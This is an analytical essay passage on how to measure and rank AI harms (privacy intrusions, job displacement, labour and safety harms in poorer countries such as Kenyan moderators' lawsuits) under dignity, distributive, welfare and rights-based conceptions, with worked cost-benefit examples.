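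Someone who dislikes a social network can leave it, though leaving has drawbacks. But a benefits claimant who refuses to be checked may lose her income, and a migrant who removes his electronic tag may go back to detention. Valuing privacy by what people would pay to keep it makes this inequality worse, because poor people can't pay much to avoid surveillance, and so they look like the cheapest people to watch.

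Watching the rich just as closely would make privacy more equal, but only by reducing theirs. Whitman describes the opposite process in continental law. Two or three centuries ago, French and German courts protected the honour only of people of high rank, and the law has gradually extended that respect to everyone, even prisoners. An assessor concerned with fair distribution could likewise ask that a courier get the privacy a company director already has.

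### Ranking a leak, an inference and constant monitoring

Consider three imaginary cases:

- **Leak:** a medical chatbot exposes the conversations and names of 100,000 patients, and criminals then defraud 1,000 of them of $2,000 each.
- **Inference:** an advertiser's model infers the sexual orientation of a million people from their posts and uses it to choose advertisements, but no human sees the results.
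- **Monitoring:** a delivery company's software follows 5,000 couriers by camera and GPS throughout their working day for a year.

| Account | Leak | Inference | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity | First | Second or third | Second or third |
| Distribution | Second | Third | First |
| Welfare, counting only later losses | First | Third | Second |
| Welfare, with lost privacy priced at $60 a person | Second | First | Third |

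On the dignity account, the leak, the inference and the monitoring can all be violations. The leak is probably the most severe, because nobody can make strangers forget what they have read. The inference affects more people than the monitoring and concerns something more intimate. But the advertiser could delete the inference, whereas nobody can undo the year the couriers spent under observation.

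Someone who judges harm by how fairly it is distributed would put the couriers first, because they are badly paid and can't easily refuse. The leak would come second, because fraud does the most damage to patients without savings. The inference would come last, as long as it affects only advertisements.

An economist who counts only later losses would rank the leak first, at $2 million. The monitoring comes second if it makes the couriers anxious or guarded, and the inference has cost nobody anything. If she also prices lost privacy at $5 a month per person, or $60 a year, the inference costs $60 million, the leak $8 million and the monitoring $300,000. A price of $80 a month would raise all three figures without changing their order. A single price for everyone is crude, though, and the monitoring would cost more than the leak's $8 million if each courier valued a year without cameras at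 more than $1,600.

The inference could also lead to worse losses later. If there were a 1-in-1,000 chance that a government which imprisons gay people would obtain the list and jail 10,000 people on it, the expected harm would be ten people jailed. An economist who counted only the losses so far would miss this risk, but a lawyer could object as soon as the model made the list.

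## Is losing a job to AI a harm if society gains?

On the comparative account, an employer who replaces a worker with software has harmed her, because she is worse off than if she had kept her job. An economist can agree and still approve of the replacement, since other people may gain more than she loses.

### The Kaldor-Hicks test

Ideally, a change makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement. Hardly any new technology meets this standard, so in 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed weaker tests, now named after them. Kaldor's example was the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, which had kept out cheap foreign grain. Repeal made bread cheaper but landlords poorer. Kaldor thought an economist could still recommend it if the gains more than covered the landlords' losses. He considered it a political question whether the landlords should be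 compensated.

Suppose an insurer replaces 100 claims handlers, each earning $60,000, with an AI system that costs $1 million a year. The insurer saves $5 million a year, some of which may reach customers as lower premiums. If every handler finds a new job at three-quarters of the old pay, together they lose $1.5 million a year. The change passes the test because the gain exceeds the loss by $3.5 million. Each handler's loss counts as $15,000 rather than $60,000 because she is still doing useful work elsewhere. Economists call such losses transition costs and subtract them from the gain.

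*Workforce in motion*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. It also estimates that about 11 million workers in declining occupations may have to move to new ones. Only about one in seven workers could do so with little or no retraining, and roughly 85 per cent of the growing jobs require a credential. The total number of jobs could therefore rise even if many of these workers never move into a new occupation.

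### Compensation that nobody pays

Amartya Sen made the best-known objection to the compensation test. If the winners do compensate the losers, the change is a Pareto improvement and nobody needs a weaker test. If they don't, it is hard to see why knowing that the winners could have paid should console the losers.

Experience with trade policy suggests that the winners seldom fully compensate the losers. In 2013 the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied American districts that competed with Chinese imports. For each extra $1,000 of imports per worker, yearly wage income fell by about $549 per adult, while government transfers rose by about $58 per person. The US programme for workers displaced by trade stopped certifying new groups of workers in July 2022 because Congress had let its authority lapse.

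The usual reply is that compensation should come through taxes and benefits. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1994 that legal rules should aim at efficiency and leave redistribution to the income tax. Redistributing through either one weakens people's incentive to work, but an inefficient rule also wastes resources. On this argument, a government that banned the insurer's system would give up $5 million a year to protect $1.5 million of wages, when it could allow the system and tax the proceeds.

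Hicks argued instead that a society which accepts every efficient change will probably make nearly everyone better off in the long run. But a claims handler who is 58 may not have enough time left to benefit. Kaplow and Shavell have a better argument, but they recommend combining efficient rules with redistribution through taxes and benefits, so a government that adopts only the efficient rules can't use their argument to justify its policy. General taxes and benefits also aren't matched to what each person lost. A handler who takes a worse job straight away may not qualify for any benefits.

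### What displacement does to people

The size of the loss matters even to an economist who leaves compensation to others. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993) followed workers in Pennsylvania who had been with their employers for at least six years and left during mass layoffs in the 1980s. Economists often study mass layoffs because an employer who dismisses hundreds of people is less likely to be singling out weak or sick workers. Five years later, these workers were still earning about 25 per cent less than they otherwise would have.

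Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) estimated how much American men with at least three years in the job lost in earnings over the 20 years after a layoff. In present value, a man lost 1.4 years of his old earnings if unemployment was below 6 per cent at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 per cent. For the 100 claims handlers, the total would be $8.4 million or $16.8 million. The insurer's savings would cover the larger sum in less than four years, so a profitable replacement would rarely fail the Kaldor-Hicks test because of lost wages.

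Some displaced workers also die sooner. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) found that the death rate of long-serving men in Pennsylvania was 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected in the year after displacement, and still 10 to 15 per cent higher 20 years later. If the increase lasted, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life. In Sweden, Marcus Eliason and Donald Storrie (2009) studied workers whose workplaces closed in 1987 and 1988. Men's mortality rose by 44 per cent over the next four years. Women's overall mortality did not rise, but suicides and deaths from alcohol roughly doubled in both sexes.

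An economist can price this risk using the value of a statistical life. If a man's yearly risk of death would have been 0.4 per cent, a rise of 50 to 100 per cent adds 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. At $10 million a life, the added risk amounts to a loss of $20,000 to $40,000 in the first year alone, more than the $15,000 a claims handler loses in pay that year. A cost-benefit analysis that includes only wages therefore leaves out much of the harm, though it could include the risk of death too.

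These studies mostly concern established workers, many of them in manufacturing, so they are less informative about young people who can't find a first job. The nearest comparison may be graduating in a recession. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that Canadians who graduated in a recession earned about 9 per cent less at first. The gap halved within five years and disappeared after ten.

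### Has AI reduced employment?

The difference between established and new workers matters because there was no wave of AI layoffs in 2026, so any effect of AI so far is more likely to appear in hiring. Goldman Sachs expects both hiring and firing to stay low for another year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US published an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. RAISE US is a new non-profit that helps workers change careers, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). The estimate compares about 31.9 million actual jobs with the 33.4 million that the 2005–2019 trend would have produced (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has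 fallen by only about 700,000 since April 2023, so many of the missing jobs were never created. The report finds that employers are not hiring these workers in the first place, and lists higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible causes besides AI.

Research on entry-level workers is more detailed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study first published in August 2025 and since extended, uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

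Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment has held up. The shortfall comes mainly from reduced hiring and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with tasks they still do themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) attribute the slump in hiring young workers to rising interest rates. They point out that advertised vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Many of these occupations are in technology and finance, which are sensitive to the cost of borrowing. Using a narrow age band also exaggerates any hiring slump. If an occupation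 has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires and fires nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because a quarter of its members turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, while older groups stay the same size.

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found the same timing in unemployment insurance claims. The risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. Once the researchers allowed for interest rates, the period after the release explained almost nothing more. People who have never had a job usually can't claim this insurance, so the claims data would miss much of the reduced hiring. The researchers therefore also examined LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onwards were already entering exposed jobs at lower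 rates than earlier graduates.

The Stanford economists rejected the interest-rate explanation in February (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*). Their later data strengthened their case, because the shortfall grew from 15 to 19 per cent in the year to June 2026, well after rates had peaked. But in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they concede that the shortfall shrinks when they account for education and is smaller in national surveys.

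Other evidence is just as divided:

- *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that new graduates with the most exposed degrees were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first and earned 13 per cent less.
- Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, even after counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking.
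- In France, employers have cut permanent hires of young people more in exposed occupations, but total employment at firms that use AI heavily is about the same as elsewhere (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, *Generative AI*).
- Anthropic's chief executive warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. In July 2026 his own head of economics wrote that he saw no significant impact on the US labour market, as reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

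AI has probably contributed to the recent part of the decline in entry-level hiring, because interest rates explain the start of the decline better than its continuation. The size of AI's contribution is still unknown.

### Who gets the gain?

Someone who uses the distributive conception wants to know more than the number of jobs. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model production as a set of tasks, each done by people or by machines. Automation displaces workers from some tasks, but it also makes production cheaper, which raises demand for the tasks they still do. Technology may also create new tasks for people.

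In the simplest version, labour's share of income equals the share of tasks that people do. Suppose people do 70 of 100 equally valuable tasks, and AI takes over 10 of them. Labour's share of income falls from 70 to 60 per cent, so total wages rise only if output grows by more than about 17 per cent (70 ÷ 60 − 1). If output grows by 5 per cent, society is richer but total wages fall by 10 per cent, and the owners of machines and software receive the whole gain plus what workers lose. If 10 new tasks also appear that only people can do, people do 70 of 110 tasks, and output has to grow by only 10 per cent to keep total wages from falling.

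The worst case for workers is therefore what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation, which is just good enough to replace people but saves little. A telephone menu that costs slightly less than a receptionist might qualify. They found that one more industrial robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of Americans in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. These robots do physical work in factories, so the figures don't apply directly to language models.

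Workers who keep their jobs can also lose income because of AI. If software could do a $60,000 employee's work for $45,000, her employer could threaten to replace her and cut her pay to $45,000. She loses $15,000 and the employer gains $15,000, so there is no net change under the Kaldor-Hicks test. An assessor concerned with distribution would find a transfer from an employee to the firm's owners, which the software made possible even if the firm never installs it. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants governments to pursue full employment partly for this reason. When employers compete for staff, workers can turn down bad offers.

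Some evidence suggests that AI is holding down wages, though it conflicts with the Stanford study, which found changes in employment but not in base pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, estimates that real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent in the occupations that use AI most, and by 10.7 per cent in the lowest-paid quarter, with no effect on employment. It puts the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Low-paid workers may also face most of the coming job losses. McKinsey expects more than 70 per cent of the decline in employment to occur in the two lowest-paid fifths of jobs, such as office support and retail.

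Not every displaced worker is badly off. A prioritarian might give less weight to a computer science graduate's loss than to the same loss for a shop assistant, since the graduate has better prospects over her life as a whole. If AI mainly reduced the pay of lawyers and programmers, the pay gap among workers could narrow while the gap between workers and shareholders grew.

### Is there a right to keep a job?

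Article 6 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises a right to work, which includes the opportunity to earn a living by work one freely chooses or accepts. States must take steps to achieve this right, such as vocational training and policies for full employment, but may do so gradually, within their available resources. The committee that monitors the treaty said in 2005 that the right is not an absolute and unconditional right to get a job, but that it includes a right not to be unfairly deprived of one. The United States has never ratified the treaty.

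Article 6 places duties on the state. Employers have duties mainly under national employment law, much of which follows the same principles as a 1982 convention of the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. Under the convention, an employer can dismiss a worker only for a valid reason related to her conduct, her capacity to do the job or the "operational requirements" of the business. Replacing her with a cheaper machine will often count as an operational requirement. Most American workers have even less protection, because their employers can dismiss them for almost any reason that isn't discriminatory or otherwise unlawful.

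The law gives workers more control over how a dismissal happens than over whether it does. Under a 1998 EU directive, an employer planning large-scale redundancies must consult workers' representatives in good time to seek agreement on avoiding the dismissals or reducing their effects. If the two sides can't agree, the employer can go ahead. In the United States, most employers with at least 100 staff must give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff but don't have to consult anyone.

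The insurer would probably have violated nobody's rights if it consulted its claims handlers properly and paid any severance it owed, even if some of them never worked again. Failing to consult them would have wronged all 100, including those who moved straight to better jobs. Rights lawyers accept this because a right to keep a particular job would oblige customers or taxpayers to keep paying for work they no longer needed, and could keep newcomers out of good jobs. Workers can reasonably demand fair treatment from the employer instead, and income and training from the state.

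Jobs that employers never created are even harder to describe as a violation. The 1.5 million missing jobs are the gap between two lines on a chart, and nobody can say which graduates would have had them. Even a graduate who could prove that a firm cancelled her future post because of AI would have had no right to it, since an employer may generally decide to hire no one. Perry compares a person's situation with how it was before, and by that comparison she hasn't lost anything either. Under the welfare test, her loss can count even if nobody can identify her.

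Discrimination is the main exception. If a firm stopped hiring young people but kept recruiting older ones, applicants in the EU could complain of age discrimination, though the firm might be able to justify its policy. In the United States, federal age discrimination law protects only people aged 40 and over. If the United States had ratified the Covenant, young Americans as a group might have a better argument against their government than against any employer, because the committee treats failure to adopt a national employment policy as a violation.

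### The value of work beyond pay

All these calculations are incomplete if people get something from work that money can't replace. The philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog (2016) list four such goods: becoming excellent at something, contributing to society, belonging to a community and gaining recognition. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. After it closed, the villagers had far more time to read but borrowed only about half as many library books.

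The people of Marienthal were also poor, so their apathy might have come from lack of money. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) tested the effects of work and money separately by randomly assigning 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh to receive a weekly cash payment, paid work of equal value, or neither. Work improved the refugees' psychological well-being much more than cash did, and 66 per cent of those with work were willing to continue for a while without pay. People in a refugee camp have little else to do, so the effect might be smaller elsewhere.

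If work has this kind of value, replacing a displaced worker's lost wages doesn't fully compensate them, and the winners may need to gain considerably more before a change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. That value would also be a reason to prefer, as Sperling does, creating jobs in care, education and public services over relying on cash payments.

But some of the value of having a job may depend on other people's expectations. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although they still had no work. Part of their unhappiness had apparently come from not doing what people of working age are expected to do. If AI left most people without jobs, that expectation might weaken, and unemployment might hurt less than it does now. That would not help people who lose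 their jobs while most of their neighbours still have theirs.

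## How should harms be counted when they fall on poorer countries?

Most of the displaced workers that economists have studied live in rich countries. But AI companies depend on people in much poorer countries, who dig up minerals, label training data and screen out violent videos so that users don't see them. An assessor who measures these people's losses in money will usually get a small figure, mainly because the people are poor.

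### Where the harms and gains fall

The Democratic Republic of Congo mined about three-quarters of the world's cobalt in 2024, according to the US Geological Survey, and some of its miners dig by hand without safety equipment. Linis-Dinco, in *Manushya's Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, counts these miners among the workers who make AI possible. But most cobalt goes into batteries for cars and portable electronics, so AI accounts for only a small part of the harm in the mines.

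AI companies are more directly responsible for the conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Linis-Dinco, who advises a Southeast Asian campaign group, says labellers in countries like the Philippines earn $1 to $3 an hour for work that includes viewing graphic violence, often without psychological support or sick leave. Newsday reported that former Facebook moderators in Nairobi told the Associated Press they had watched horrific content eight hours a day for about $414 a month.

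The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres use about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and that the United States, China and Europe account for some 85 per cent of this. Most of the strain that data centres put on power grids is therefore outside the poorest countries, though the greenhouse gases affect everyone. The effects of water use are local, so a data centre that uses little of a country's water may still compete with farmers for wells in a dry district.

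People in poorer countries often get a worse product too. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5, a model from August 2025, got about 9 per cent of exam questions wrong in Spanish and about 19 per cent wrong in Yoruba, which tens of millions of West Africans speak.

Most of the gains go to richer countries. The UN's trade and development agency reported in 2025 that 100 companies, mainly American and Chinese, do 40 per cent of the world's corporate research and development. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated the same year that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries.

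### How a money measure shrinks a loss

Suppose a moderator's job leaves her too ill to work for a year. If she earns $414 a month in Nairobi, she loses about $5,000 in wages. A Facebook moderator in Phoenix, Arizona, who earned $28,800 a year when The Verge investigated in 2019, would lose nearly six times as much from the same illness.

Deaths in poor countries also count for less, because the value of a statistical life (VSL) depends on what people can afford to pay for safety. Economists who lack good local data often take the VSL of a rich country and adjust it for income:

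*V*₂ = *V*₁ × (*y*₂ / *y*₁)ᵏ

Here *V*₁ and *y*₁ are the VSL and average income in the rich country, and *V*₂ and *y*₂ are those in the poor one. The exponent *k* is the income elasticity, roughly the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1 per cent.

Suppose average income is $80,000 in the rich country and $2,000 in the poor one, roughly as in the United States and Kenya, and the rich country's VSL is $10 million. If *k* is 1, the poor country's VSL is $250,000. Some economists use a *k* of 1.5 for poor countries because people there spend most of their income on necessities. That lowers the poor country's VSL to about $40,000.

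Suppose a chip company can afford only one of two safety programmes. One would prevent 5 deaths a year at factories in the rich country, and the other would prevent 100 deaths a year at mines in the poor one. In the table, *k* is 1.

| Method | One death, rich country | One death, poor country | 5 deaths, rich country | 100 deaths, poor country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National values | $10 million | $250,000 | $50 million | $25 million |
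| Equal values | $5 million | $5 million | $25 million | $500 million |
| Mild distributional weights | $10 million | $1.6 million | $50 million | $158 million |
| Stronger distributional weights | $10 million | $10 million | $50 million | $1 billion |

With national values, the company should protect the factory workers, even though the other programme would save 20 times as many lives. The remaining three methods rank that programme first.

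The stronger distributional weights are inversely proportional to income, so a dollar in the poor country counts 40 times as much, which exactly cancels the difference between the two VSLs. The mild weights use the square root of the income ratio, so the dollar counts only 6.3 times as much. The British Treasury uses steeper weights than either, with an exponent of 1.3, which would make a death in the poor country count about three times as much as one in the rich country. A prioritarian might accept that, but someone who thinks all lives count equally would not.

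The choice of method can also determine whether a programme is worth having. If the programme at the mines costs $30 million a year, it fails a cost-benefit test when each life is valued at $250,000 but easily passes when each is valued at $5 million.

Economists have a good reason to value lives at a lower figure in poorer countries when making some decisions. If Kenya's government valued each life at $10 million when it built roads, it would spend money on crash barriers that Kenyans would rather spend on food and clinics. The low figure is reasonable when the same people pay for the safety and benefit from it, but much harder to defend when a foreign company creates the danger and keeps the profit. In 1991 Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, signed a memo arguing that polluting industries should move to the countries with the lowest wages, because illness and death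 cost least there. He later said the memo was sarcastic, but its conclusion follows from using a different value of life for each country.

Governments don't usually place a lower value on the lives of their own poorer citizens. The US Department of Transportation, for example, uses the same value of a statistical life (VSL) for everyone. Anyone who uses a lower figure for poorer countries needs to explain why income should matter between countries but not within one.

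### Does justice stop at the border?

Philosophers disagree about whether rules of fair distribution apply worldwide. Cosmopolitans think they do. Charles Beitz argued in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979) that trade and investment have joined countries in a single system of cooperation, so Rawls's difference principle should apply globally. On this view, a content moderator in Nairobi and a shareholder in California belong to the same system, and the inequality between them is just only if it benefits the world's worst off.

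Few people deny that we have a duty not to harm others. Thomas Pogge argues in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that rich countries violate this duty by imposing international rules that foreseeably keep people poor. One such rule lets whoever controls a country sell its natural resources, even if they took power by force. This gives people a reason to seize power and helps explain why a country as rich in minerals as Congo can remain so poor. A company that buys Congo's cobalt benefits from the rule even if it breaks no law.

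Rawls himself rejected a global difference principle. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he held that richer peoples must help poorer ones establish decent institutions, but that this duty ends once those institutions exist. He imagined two countries that start equally wealthy. One industrialises while the other prefers a slower life, and decades later the first is twice as rich. Rawls saw no reason to tax the first to benefit the second. The example fits AI badly because few countries have had the money, chips and engineers to choose whether to build leading models.

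Thomas Nagel's *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) gives a different reason for limiting duties of fair distribution to fellow citizens. A state forces its citizens to obey rules that it makes in their name, so it owes them a justification for the inequalities those rules produce. No world government does this, and trade alone doesn't create the same obligation. It seems strange, though, that a state could owe people less because it ignored them. On Nagel's view, if the United States bars the sale of advanced chips to another country, it need not justify the resulting inequality to the people there, because it never claimed to act in their name.

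Rawls and Nagel still accept that basic human rights apply everywhere, so they can condemn forced labour in Congo or Kenya as firmly as Beitz does. They disagree with him about the gap in growth that the IMF economists expect. Beitz considers a gap that doesn't benefit the poorest unjust even if every country gets richer, while Rawls does not, provided each country has decent institutions.

### Duties along the supply chain

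The rights-based conception avoids part of this dispute, because human rights don't depend on nationality or income. But it's hard to establish who has a duty to protect them. The UN committee that monitors the treaty on economic, social and cultural rights said in 2017 that states must take reasonable steps to stop companies they can control from violating those rights abroad. The treaty does not bind the United States, where many of the largest AI companies are based.

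Companies are responsible for harms in their supply chains under the UN's Guiding Principles, but courts rarely enforce this. Injured Congolese miners and the families of miners who died sued Apple, Alphabet, Dell, Microsoft and Tesla in the United States. Many of the miners were children. In 2024 an appeals court accepted that the plaintiffs had standing to seek damages but dismissed the case, ruling that buying cobalt through a global supply chain did not make the companies participants in a venture with the mines. The European Union adopted a binding due diligence law that year, but has since limited it to very large companies, postponed it to July 2029 and dropped an EU-wide rule that would have let victims sue.

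Linis-Dinco, like the law professor Margot Kaminski, objects to treating violations as risks. She also calls outsourcing firms the industry's "shock absorber" because they take the legal blame for conditions that their clients' prices make likely. She is wrong that the OECD's guidance ignores labellers, since one of the guidance's examples concerns workers traumatised by the pictures they label. But her description of outsourcing fits what Meta, Facebook's owner, has argued in Kenya.

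### The moderators' cases in Kenya

In 2019 the outsourcing company Sama recruited Daniel Motaung from South Africa to moderate Facebook posts in Nairobi. He says its job advertisements were misleading and did not warn him about disturbing content. Doctors later diagnosed him with post-traumatic stress disorder and severe depression. Sama fired him soon after he tried to form a union, and says it did so because he had bullied colleagues. In May 2022 he sued Sama and Meta, alleging forced labour, human trafficking and union-busting. Sama calls the allegations inaccurate and Meta says it was never his employer, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*.

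Motaung wants outsourced moderators to have the same health care and pay scale as Meta's own employees. Sama's late founder defended its wages by saying that far higher pay would "distort local labor markets". Her argument has some merit for pay, since $414 a month is more than twice Kenya's average income per person, but it doesn't apply to psychological care, because a video of a murder is as disturbing in Nairobi as in California.

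In a second case, begun in March 2023, more than 180 moderators sued for unfair dismissal after Sama closed its moderation centre. According to DW's *Kenya*, Sama gave economic reasons for the closure, while the moderators attribute it to their complaints and attempts to unionise. They also allege that Meta's next contractor, Majorel, blacklisted them. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that none of those who applied there got an interview.

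Meta spent years arguing that Kenyan courts could not hear the cases because it is an American and Irish company. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* explains how it lost. In February 2023 a judge let Motaung's case continue, partly because Meta sells advertising in Kenya, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed both cases to proceed. In June 2023 another judge had issued interim orders that called Meta the moderators' "true employer" and told it to provide medical and psychological care. Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) calls the June ruling probably the first of its kind anywhere, though Foxglove, a British non-profit, supports the moderators. If courts elsewhere followed that ruling, a company could no longer escape its duties to workers by hiring them through another company.

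Later progress has been slow. Mediation failed in 2023. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that a judge postponed rulings in both cases on 12 February 2026. In April the labour court ruled in favour of 187 former moderators, according to Ground News' *Kenya* (2026). The dispute seems to have continued, since *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, a human-rights group, was still calling for compensation in November.

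Claims based on rights can be far larger than lost wages. In *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, Muthoni describes a suit for 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million for each moderator. That is about 167 years' pay at the wage the Nairobi moderators reported.

In a third case, two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified hatred during the war in Tigray. One of the Ethiopians is the son of Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor whom gunmen killed in November 2021, three weeks after a Facebook post first targeted him. Nothias reports that the claimants want Meta to hire enough moderators with the right languages and to create a restitution fund of 1.6 billion dollars. In April 2025 the High Court agreed to hear the case because Facebook had a moderation centre in Nairobi when the claimants sued. The centre stopped moderating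 three months after they filed, so the same argument might have failed had they sued later. The parties were due back in court on 12 November 2026 to argue over new evidence (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*).

Kenya has the clearest duty to protect these workers, but its government also wants outsourcing jobs, and Gathimba thinks it has effectively taken Meta's side. Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026) report in *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* that Sama took its legal problem to the president. So when a poor country's government accepts certain risks, that does not mean its workers have accepted them too.

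### What poor countries lose if AI is slower

The government's interest in jobs is understandable. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi after Meta ended another contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). The work included labelling data for Meta's smart glasses, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. A labeller who lacks proper care may be worse off than she would be with it, but still better off than she would be without the job. Campaigners reasonably demand that care, but a company can respond by leaving.

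Poor countries may also have the most to gain from using AI, because they have few doctors and teachers. In 2025 researchers from OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, compared clinicians with and without an AI assistant over nearly 40,000 patient visits. Those with the assistant made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, though their patients did not report a clearly better recovery. In Nigeria, a World Bank trial found that six weeks of after-school lessons with a chatbot raised pupils' test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, a large gain for a short programme. The comparison group got no extra lessons, so some of this gain probably came from the extra teaching time.

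The benefits of AI don't always reach the people who need them most. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave 640 Kenyan small-business owners either an AI adviser or a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference. Owners who were already doing well did about 15 per cent better with it, while those doing badly did about 8 per cent worse.

National VSLs shrink these benefits just as they shrink the harms. If better diagnosis prevented 1,000 deaths in the poor country of the earlier example, the benefit would be valued at $250 million, the same as preventing 25 deaths in the rich one. An assessor who rejects that valuation for deaths in the mines must also reject it for lives saved in the clinics, and so give more weight to the harm from delay.

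The size of that loss depends on what a government slows down. Strict limits on deployment could take useful tools away from clinics that already have them, while a pause in training stronger models would delay only further improvements. The assistant in the Nairobi clinics ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released the year before.

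## What order do AI risks take under each conception?

The choice between saving factory workers in a rich country and miners in a poor one depended on how the company valued a life. Anyone ranking AI risks has to make many more choices of this kind, because they have to compare deaths with lost money, lost privacy and lost jobs.

### Four invented risks

The four cases below are invented and use round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. Everyone has an income of $60,000 unless otherwise stated. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is again $10 million.

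- A (benefits): a biased system takes $5,000 from each of 10,000 claimants who live on $10,000.
- B (privacy): companies' use of personal data costs 100 million people $2 each.
- C (automation): AI costs 100,000 workers $40,000 each and gives 100 million consumers $60 each.
- D (extinction): there is a 1-in-10-million chance that AI kills all 8 billion people.

| Case | Net loss in dollars | Net loss in logarithmic utility | Largest loss to one person, given its probability |
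|---|---|---|---|
| A: benefits | $50 million (third) | 6,900 (third) | $5,000 (second) |
| B: privacy | $200 million (second) | 3,300 (fourth) | $2 (third) |
| C: automation | Gain of $2 billion (fourth) | 9,900 (second) | $40,000 (first) |
| D: extinction | $8 billion (first) | 133,000 (first) | $1 (fourth) |

The dollar column adds up gains and losses. The extinction risk amounts to 800 expected deaths, which cost $8 billion at $10 million each.

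In the next column, a person's well-being is the natural logarithm of her income, so losing half her income lowers it by 0.69 units whether she is rich or poor. A worker whose pay falls from $60,000 to $20,000 loses 1.10 units, and 100,000 such workers lose about 109,860. Consumers gain only about 0.001 units each and about 99,950 together, which leaves a net loss of roughly 9,900. For someone earning $60,000, an extra dollar is worth 1/60,000 of a unit, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 167 units.

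Both columns apply the aggregate-welfare conception, but they give different results on whether automation does net harm. Automation is an improvement in dollars if each consumer gains more than $40, and in logarithmic utility if each gains more than about $66, so the results differ only in the narrow range between those amounts. If consumers still gained $60 but each worker lost $37,000 instead of $40,000, automation would be an improvement on both measures.

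Where privacy ranks depends on how the economist arrived at $2. In the American survey described earlier, the median person demanded 16 times as much to give up privacy as she would pay to keep it. If $2 is what people would pay to keep their privacy, then at that ratio they would demand $32 to give it up. Using $32 would raise the total loss to $3.2 billion, or about 53,000 units, and move privacy from last to second in the ranking by logarithmic utility.

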